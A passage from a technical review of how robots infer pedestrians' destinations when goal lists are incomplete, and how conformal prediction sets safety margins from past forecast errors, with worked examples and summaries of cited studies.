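In eight trials with a quadcopter or a four-legged robot as the target, each step of the method took 1.83 milliseconds on average on a desktop processor. With 150 goals and a finer map, it still took under 5 milliseconds. The main drawback of a long list is therefore a wider forecast, unlike with the BA-FRS.

### A destination anywhere

The robot can also do without a list and treat the destination as an unknown position r, to be estimated like the person's speed. Liang, Ahmad and Godsill (2023), in *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition*, do this for drones and other tracked objects. In one dimension, their model of the velocity v is

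dv = η·(r − x)·dt − ρ·v·dt + σ·dB

The first term pulls the object towards r, the second acts as drag, and the third adds random disturbances. In one version, r stays constant until it jumps to a new value at an unknown time. The algorithm keeps many particles, each a guess at the jump times. Given those times, a Kalman filter, the standard method for linear models with Gaussian noise, estimates the position and destination. The algorithm weights each particle by how well it predicted the latest measurement. When too few particles have most of the weight, it replaces unlikely particles with copies of likely ones.

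The result is a probability density for the destination over the whole area. An operator can pick any region afterwards and integrate the density over it to find the probability that the object is going there.

On 100 simulated tracks, where the error in position measurements had a standard deviation of 15 metres, this version misplaced the destination by 14.1 metres on average. When Liang and colleagues gave the algorithm a list that contained all the true waypoints, the error fell to 12.1 metres. Working without the perfect list therefore added about two metres of error, which is a small loss if the alternative is an incomplete list.

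Sampling can also omit goals. If a robot draws 50 particles at random from the ring of 36 goals, any given goal has a 24% chance of getting none. A goal with no particles stays off the list unless the algorithm can add it back.

### "None of these"

The robot can keep a shorter list of goals and add the hypothesis that the person is going to none of them. *Introducing doubt in Bayesian model comparison* (2008) assigns a prior to this kind of unknown model and calls the model's posterior probability "doubt".

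But Bayes' rule also needs an action model for this hypothesis. The simplest choice is the random walker with β = 0, whom *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes as indifferent. With this model, the new hypothesis in the running example becomes more probable relative to a listed goal only when the person steps more than 69° away from that goal's direction. The person walking to g₃ moves at 45° to the direction of each listed goal, so every step lowers the belief in "none of these".

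A narrower action model for the listed goals would help here. So would a different version of "none of these", in which the person walks in one steady but unknown direction. The table shows how many steps the belief in "none of these" takes to reach 0.9, from a prior of 0.01:

| Person's heading | Any heading at each step, goals with 45° of noise | Any heading at each step, goals with 15° of noise | One steady unknown direction, 45° of noise throughout |
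|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, to g₃ | never | 4 | 19 |
| +10°, to an unlisted goal | never | 14 | 30 |
| 180°, away from both | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The 15° model detects g₃ quickly but also raises false alarms. If someone going to g₁ really has 45° of heading noise, each step adds 2.2 nats on average in favour of "none of these" over g₁, as much as a step straight towards g₃ does. The prior matters less, since raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the 19 steps in the last column to 14.

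*Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis* (2022) suggests a fallback distribution that can put extra probability where the listed models put little. For a pedestrian, this would be on headings away from every listed goal. The robot would then sooner detect people who turn round, but g₃ would be even harder to detect because it lies between the listed goals.

The robot can detect that the person is going elsewhere without knowing where. If the "none of these" hypothesis makes every heading equally likely, it gives the random forecast in which steps cancel out, so a robot that has become sure of this hypothesis should switch to the full forward reachable set. If the hypothesis instead assumes a steady heading, the robot can infer the direction from the observed steps. Using this version amounts to adding the ring of goals to the list with a small total prior.

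Keeping the listed goals and spreading some of the prior over all directions may be the best compromise for a robot with a fairly good list. Suppose g₁ and g₂ each have a prior of 0.4 and the remaining 0.2 is spread over all directions. After one step towards g₁, the forecast gives an 80% chance that the person will stay within 30° of that direction, almost as high as with the two goals alone. For the person walking to g₃, the corridor's probability is 1.3% after one observed step and 13% after nine. It exceeds the 1% limit long before an unlisted goal becomes nearly certain.

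Ahmad, Langdon and colleagues (2017), in *If and When a Driver or Passenger is Returning to Vehicle*, tested a "none of these" hypothesis on a real walker. They used a phone's position readings to infer whether its owner was walking back to a parked car. Under the hypothesis that the owner is returning, the model requires the track to end at the car at an unknown time. This adapts a technique that Ahmad, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Intent Prediction in Object Tracking Using Bridging Distributions*, developed for a list of possible destinations. Under the "none of these" hypothesis, that the owner is going elsewhere, the model assumes roughly constant velocity and no particular endpoint.

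In one of two recorded tracks, the person walked towards the car and then past it. Until about 125 seconds into the track, the system inferred that they were returning to the car, and then it quickly changed its estimate. Ahmad and colleagues note that it could not have detected the error sooner, because until then the person moved just like someone going to the car. They suggest putting information such as the time of day or the owner's calendar into the prior. A robot in a public building will rarely have that much information about a stranger.

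### Proposing goals while watching

Instead of keeping every possible goal in memory, the robot can think of new ones as it needs them. The 2020 method by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues already restores goals that the sampling has dropped, favouring those that look close to the agent's current state, but it draws them from a fixed goal set. In later work, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, let the observer generate goals that it has not considered before. After each action, the algorithm

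1. proposes N new goals suggested by what the agent has just done,
2. weights each new goal by its prior and by how well it explains all the actions so far, divided by the probability of proposing it,
3. multiplies the weights of the older goals by the probability of the latest action,
4. resamples the whole collection down to N.

The division in the second step keeps the algorithm from using the same evidence twice. A robot that proposes only directions within 15° of the person's last heading is 12 times as likely to propose any one of them as a robot that chooses from the full circle. Without the division, the proposed goals would get 12 times too much weight because the robot had looked for goals that fit.

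Scoring new goals on the whole history also lets the robot become confident in them sooner. If the robot notices the door at g₃ after the person has walked five steps straight ahead, and gives it a prior of 0.1, those five steps raise the belief in it to 0.57. Four more steps raise it to 0.91. A robot that scored the door only from the moment it was added would need nine further steps to reach 0.91.

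Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the algorithm as a model of how people infer goals. They had 100 participants watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word, which could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. If the stack reads "ink", "pink" is a natural guess, but it becomes implausible if the person places a "t" on a "p" elsewhere. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the algorithm's guesses and people's was 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over 145 to 807 words and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposals without the Bayesian check. The algorithm matched people best when it kept only two hypotheses at a time. This is evidence about how people reason, and a robot that has to avoid people should keep more than two.

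A walking person gives fewer clues about their goal than a half-built word does. The robot could propose as goals the doors, chairs and counters it sees, or places where people have stopped before. Pérez-Hurtado, Capitán and colleagues learn goals from people's trajectories in *An Extension of GHMMs for Environments With Occlusions and Automatic Goal Discovery*. They point out that learning methods usually place goals where trajectories end, but a mobile robot often loses sight of people before they arrive. Such a method would then record the edge of the robot's view as a popular destination. *Modeling and Inferring Human Intents and Latent Functional Objects for Trajectory Prediction* (2016) also infers from trajectories which places attract people, and allows someone to visit several in turn.

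*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) uses a language model to add goals during a conversation and remove those that seem unlikely, undesirable or unsafe. Removing unsafe goals makes sense when a robot is deciding what to help with, but a robot that predicts human motion should keep them because a person may walk towards a hazard.

Proposals based on behaviour also come late, because the robot must first see the person take some steps. Until then, its list is still incomplete, so it needs some prior probability on unlisted directions to cover those steps.

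### Movement without a destination

Even a set with a goal in every cell leaves out people who are not going to any one place. Suppose someone on the phone takes three steps ahead, turns round and takes three steps back. With the ring of goals and the Gaussian action model, a goal straight ahead fits the first three steps perfectly and the last three very badly. A goal at +90° or −90° fits all six steps moderately badly, so it scores higher overall. If the robot assumes a fixed goal, its belief concentrates on these two sideways directions, where the person has never walked, and each becomes e¹², or about 160,000, times as probable as straight ahead. The noisily rational model does better because the six steps cancel out, which leaves the belief spread equally over the ring. Allowing changes of goal also helps, although the forecast will still be wrong each time the person turns.

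The robot's hypotheses can describe more than a destination. This matters when a person has a purpose but doesn't know where they will end up, as when searching for lost keys. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference* (2021) uses logical formulas as hypotheses, such as "always avoid this region and eventually visit those two", and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. A designer could use a formula to describe pacing as repeatedly returning to two spots. But the list of formulas is also finite, and somebody has to think of each one.

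Adding goals also doesn't help with obstacles that the robot can't see. When someone going to g₂ steps at +20° to avoid a spill, the two-goal model still gives a 28% chance that they will be within 30° of the direction of g₂ nine steps later. The ring gives only 21%, because it contains goals near +20° and the detour looks like a direct path to one of them.

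## Can safety margins come from observed errors instead of the model's probabilities?

Even with a long list of goals, the designer still has to choose priors, noise levels and thresholds, and a bad choice can make the forecast too narrow. A robot can instead record how far its earlier forecasts were from where people actually went, and stay at least that far from the positions it forecasts next. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets this margin so that forecasts miss no more than a chosen share of people. It assumes nothing about how people choose their headings, but it assumes that the next person resembles the people on record.

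### Ranking past errors

The designer first chooses a score for how wrong a forecast was, such as the distance between the predicted and actual positions three seconds later. The robot then

1. computes the score for n past walks that the predictor did not learn from,
2. sorts the scores from smallest to largest,
3. takes the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as its margin.

Here α is the miss rate the designer accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past walks and a miss rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The planner draws a circle of that radius around the predicted position and stays outside it.

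Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give a short proof that this works in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. It requires the past scores and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest past score. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Errors from 99 separate people are much better for this purpose than 99 errors from a single walk, which reveal little about the next person.

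The proof holds for any predictor, so a bad one still gets the promised coverage, but with a wide margin. Suppose that in the running example the robot always predicts a straight walk to the more probable goal. Someone who goes to g₁ when the robot predicted g₂ is 4.2 metres from the predicted position after three seconds. If at least five of the 99 past people did this, the margin is at least 4.2 metres, and the circle covers about two thirds of the area the new person could reach.

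### An average over people

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, stress that the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over both the past cases and the new one. Coverage may therefore be below 95% for some kinds of people.

A person walking to the unlisted goal g₃ is 2.3 metres from the forecast after three seconds, whichever listed goal the robot predicts. Suppose everyone else stays within 0.8 metres of the forecast. If at least five of the 99 past people walked to g₃, the margin, which is the 95th smallest error, is 2.3 metres and covers the next person who goes there. If four or fewer did, the margin is at most 0.8 metres and doesn't cover anyone who walks to g₃. The 5% of people whom the method may miss can therefore all have the same rare goal.

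The robot could keep separate records for people who enter by different doors. For a 5% miss rate, it would need at least 19 past cases for each door. It can't keep separate records for each goal in the same way, because the new person's goal is unknown.

Coverage also depends on which 99 people are on record. By a formula that Binny and Dixit use, about one in ten sets of 99 people gives a margin that covers 92% of new people or fewer. With 999 people, the figure is 94%.

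### Covering every step of a walk

A planner needs the person to stay within the margin at every step of the forecast. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) divides the allowed miss rate equally among the steps. With 20 steps and a total of 5%, the person may be outside the margin 0.25% of the time at each step. The chance of at least one miss during the forecast is then at most 5%, however the errors at different steps are related.

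This method needs at least 399 past cases to give a finite margin. With fewer, the required position, ⌈0.9975·(n + 1)⌉, is beyond the end of the list, and the margin is infinite. With exactly 399, each step's margin is the largest error on record, so one unusual person can set it. For example, someone who turned round and walked away from both goals would be 5.5 metres from the forecast after three seconds, and the robot would apply that margin to everyone.

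A score for the whole walk avoids dividing the miss rate. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use the largest error at any time:

s = max over t of ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖

where ŷ(t) is the predicted position and y(t) the actual one. Each walk now has one score, so 19 past walks are enough for a finite margin at 5%. The drawback is that the margin has the same radius throughout. A person going to g₃ is only 0.77 metres from the forecast after one second, but a margin wide enough for the third second would keep the robot 2.3 metres away from the start. Dividing each error by the number of seconds ahead before taking the maximum solves this, because the margin then grows from 0.77 to 2.3 metres. The designer has to fix such a scale without looking at the cases that set the margin.

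### Planning with fixed margins

Lindemann and colleagues propose a planner that keeps the robot at least a safety distance plus the margin away from each predicted position, and replans at every step. If the person is within the margin of the predicted position, the robot is at least the safety distance away from them. The guarantee also requires that the planner always finds a path and that the robot's movements don't change how people walk.

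In the first test, a neural network predicted the paths of three simulated pedestrians over 20 steps. The margin for each step was the 1,996th smallest error from 2,000 past cases. The pedestrians stayed within all the margins in 498 of 500 new cases, or 99.6%, although the target was 95%. Dividing the allowed miss rate among the steps had made the margins wider than necessary.

In the second test, a simulated car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians, and it came closer to them than the safety distance in one of 100 runs. Lindemann and colleagues present this as confirmation of their theorem, but the planner they tested doesn't meet its conditions. They had too few recordings, so they calculated margins for a task of 30 steps when the run had 60. For each number of steps ahead, they used the smallest margin found at any starting time. They also let the planner violate the margins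 at a penalty when it could not satisfy them. The result is still good evidence that the planner works in this simulation.

### Margins that adapt during an encounter

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, adjust the margin while the robot watches. They replace α in the ranking rule with a value a that changes after each observation:

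a(t+1) = a(t) + γ·(α − e(t))

Here e(t) is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit), and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers a, which widens the margin. With α = 0.05, it takes 19 hits to undo one miss. The robot must wait three seconds to check a three-second forecast, so margins for distant steps adapt late.

The guarantee doesn't need exchangeability, so it applies even to the first person who walks to g₃. But it covers only forecasts one step ahead, and only their average over time. After T updates, the average miss rate is at most

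α + (a(0) + γ) / (γ·T)

With α, a(0) and γ all at 0.05, this limit on the average miss rate is 6% after 200 readings but 45% after five. A robot that takes one reading per second and passes someone in five seconds gets almost no protection from it. The limit also applies only to the average, so the misses could all come when the robot is closest to the person.

Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to dodge a frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each accepted miss rate:

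| Method | Planner found a path, α = 2.5% | Same, α = 5% | Average smallest distance, α = 2.5% | Same, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margins | 83.8% | 80.9% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Margins from resampled errors | 87.4% | 90.3% | 14.2 | 5.0 |
| Gaussian margins from a Kalman filter | 97.1% | 97.6% | 5.3 | 4.3 |

The distances are in the simulation's units. Adaptive margins let the drone pass closer, and it still avoided the frisbee at least 99.2% of the time when the planner had a path. But the planner found a path less often than with the other methods, and the safety guarantee assumes that it always finds one. Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden jumps in the margin when γ is too large.

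Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, deal with missing paths in a method for robots in crowds. Their planner first treats the margins as penalties, so that it always produces a path, and then checks whether the path stays clear of them. If it doesn't, the robot checks a set of fallback manoeuvres, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none of these passes, the robot brakes anyway and records the step as uncertified. The share of steps at which the robot comes too close to someone is at most

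α + r(T) + share of uncertified steps + share of steps with an untracked person

where r(T) is an allowance that shrinks as the number of steps T grows, but only in proportion to 1/log T. If the robot can't certify any action in 20% of steps, the bound is at least 25% with α = 5%, however long it runs. This is a weak guarantee in a dense crowd, but it doesn't hide the steps at which the planner failed. Guo and colleagues report a good balance of safety and efficiency in simulation and on a four-legged robot.

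A circular margin can also waste space, because errors can be larger in one direction than another. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, a 2026 paper, replaces the circle with an ellipse that adapts to recent errors. If people tend to deviate sideways from the forecast, as the person walking to g₃ partly does, an ellipse can free up space in front of and behind them.

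### When the robot's own plan changes the errors

Margins based on past errors have a further problem when people react to the robot. A wider margin changes the robot's path, people respond to the new path, and the errors recorded earlier don't represent the new situation.

When other vehicles react to the robot, margins calibrated on old errors can become too narrow or too wide. Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly, running the robot with its latest margins and collecting new errors each time. In a simulation with three vehicles that all avoided one another, the accepted miss rate was 10%. The actual rate was 40.4% with margins calibrated once and 11.0% with repeated calibration, or 7.1% if the predictor was also retrained. With two vehicles and an accepted rate of 15%, calibrating once gave a miss rate of only 0.3%. Those margins were too wide, and the vehicle reached its goal without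 a collision in 90.5% of runs, compared with 96.5% after repeated calibration.

The guarantee from repeated calibration holds once the margins have stopped changing. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on cooperating robots, points out that this convergence doesn't ensure coverage after each update. In the three-vehicle test, Binny and Dixit found that the margins started to change again in longer runs of the version without retraining.

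Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead widen the margin before each change of plan:

new margin = q + L·d

where q is the margin from the latest errors, d is the size of the change in the robot's controls, and L limits how far such a change can shift the person's path. In a test with simulated quadcopters, the margin started at 8 metres. The first errors gave q = 1.31 metres, but the next margin was 3.82 metres, to allow for reactions to the new plan. After five updates it was about 1 metre.

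In another simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a car, and the predictor was deliberately designed to leave out this reaction. The target was for 90% of the pedestrian's paths to stay within the margin throughout.

| How the robot set its margin | Paths within the margin |
|---|---|
| Calibrated once, then kept fixed | near zero |
| Recalibrated after each change of plan, with no allowance for reactions | near zero at first, then recovered |
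| Recalibrated with the allowance | at the target throughout |

The method met its target here because the simulated pedestrian followed a smooth rule, so a limit L existed. A real person startled by a robot may not react in proportion to the change in its path. The method also used 1,000 runs for each update, which would be hard for a robot to collect in a building.

While the robot plans, Huang and colleagues' method simulates people reacting to its current plan, computes the margins from the forecast errors, and replans. In 100 simulated tests with ten people, 93% of forecasts stayed within these margins at all five steps, compared with 85% for margins calculated in advance from people walking without a robot. Both exceeded the guaranteed 75%. The better coverage did not produce more successful runs: the robot succeeded in 98% of tests with the simulator's margins and 99% with those calculated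 in advance. The same model of human motion controlled the people in the simulator and in the tests. With real people, the margins would still depend on having the right model in the simulator, one that includes the places they go and the ways they react.

### Calibrated and chosen thresholds

The BA-FRS also uses a model to rank a person's possible actions and then excludes the least likely ones. The designer chooses its cutoff, the action threshold δ, whereas conformal prediction sets the cutoff from past errors.

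A designer could combine the two by calibrating δ. For each past walk, the robot updates its belief as usual and records the lowest density of any step the person took. With 99 walks and a 5% miss rate, the ranking rule sets δ to the fifth lowest of these densities. If the next person is exchangeable with the past ones, there is at least a 95% chance that all their steps pass the threshold, which keeps them inside the forecast.

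If all 99 people walked straight to g₁, g₂ or g₃, and at least five went to a listed goal, the fifth lowest density is 0.29. At a 50/50 belief, the admissible headings then lie within 45° of straight ahead. If five of the 99 had instead turned round and walked away, δ would be 0.0056, low enough to admit every heading for the first step. Calibration also adjusts δ to the program's heading units.

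Calibration can also correct an action model that is too narrow. With 15° of heading noise and δ = 0.1, the forecast excludes the person walking to g₃. If at least five of the 99 people observed earlier went there, calibration would lower δ to 0.017 or less, and walking straight ahead would be admissible. However, if the action model is broad enough, a δ chosen without calibration can protect the person walking to g₃ even if nobody has gone there before.

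### The first person to walk to a new goal

The first recorded walk to g₃ doesn't by itself break the conformal guarantee. If the door has always been there and one visitor in 200 uses it, the new person is still exchangeable with the past ones. The forecast may miss them, but that miss counts toward the accepted 5% miss rate.

If the door has only just opened, exchangeability fails because nobody on record could have used it. If 30% of visitors now go there and the margin is still 0.8 metres, the robot misses at least 30% of people instead of 5%. If it adds new visitors to its record of 99, the margin reaches 2.3 metres after about 20 of them, six of whom used the door. Adding g₃ to the goal set doesn't restore the guarantee. It may make the errors smaller, but the robot needs new cases to check whether it does.

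Lindemann and colleagues suggest robust conformal prediction, which sets a margin that holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of the recorded one. This can handle small changes. If up to 3% of people may switch to a new goal, calibrating for a 2% miss rate keeps overall coverage at 95%. If 30% may switch to a goal anywhere, only a margin covering the whole forward reachable set can guarantee 95%.

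*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) combines conformal margins with a safe fallback controller for autonomous navigation in situations unlike those in the recorded data. The robot still has to detect such a situation in time, which is difficult with a new door at g₃.
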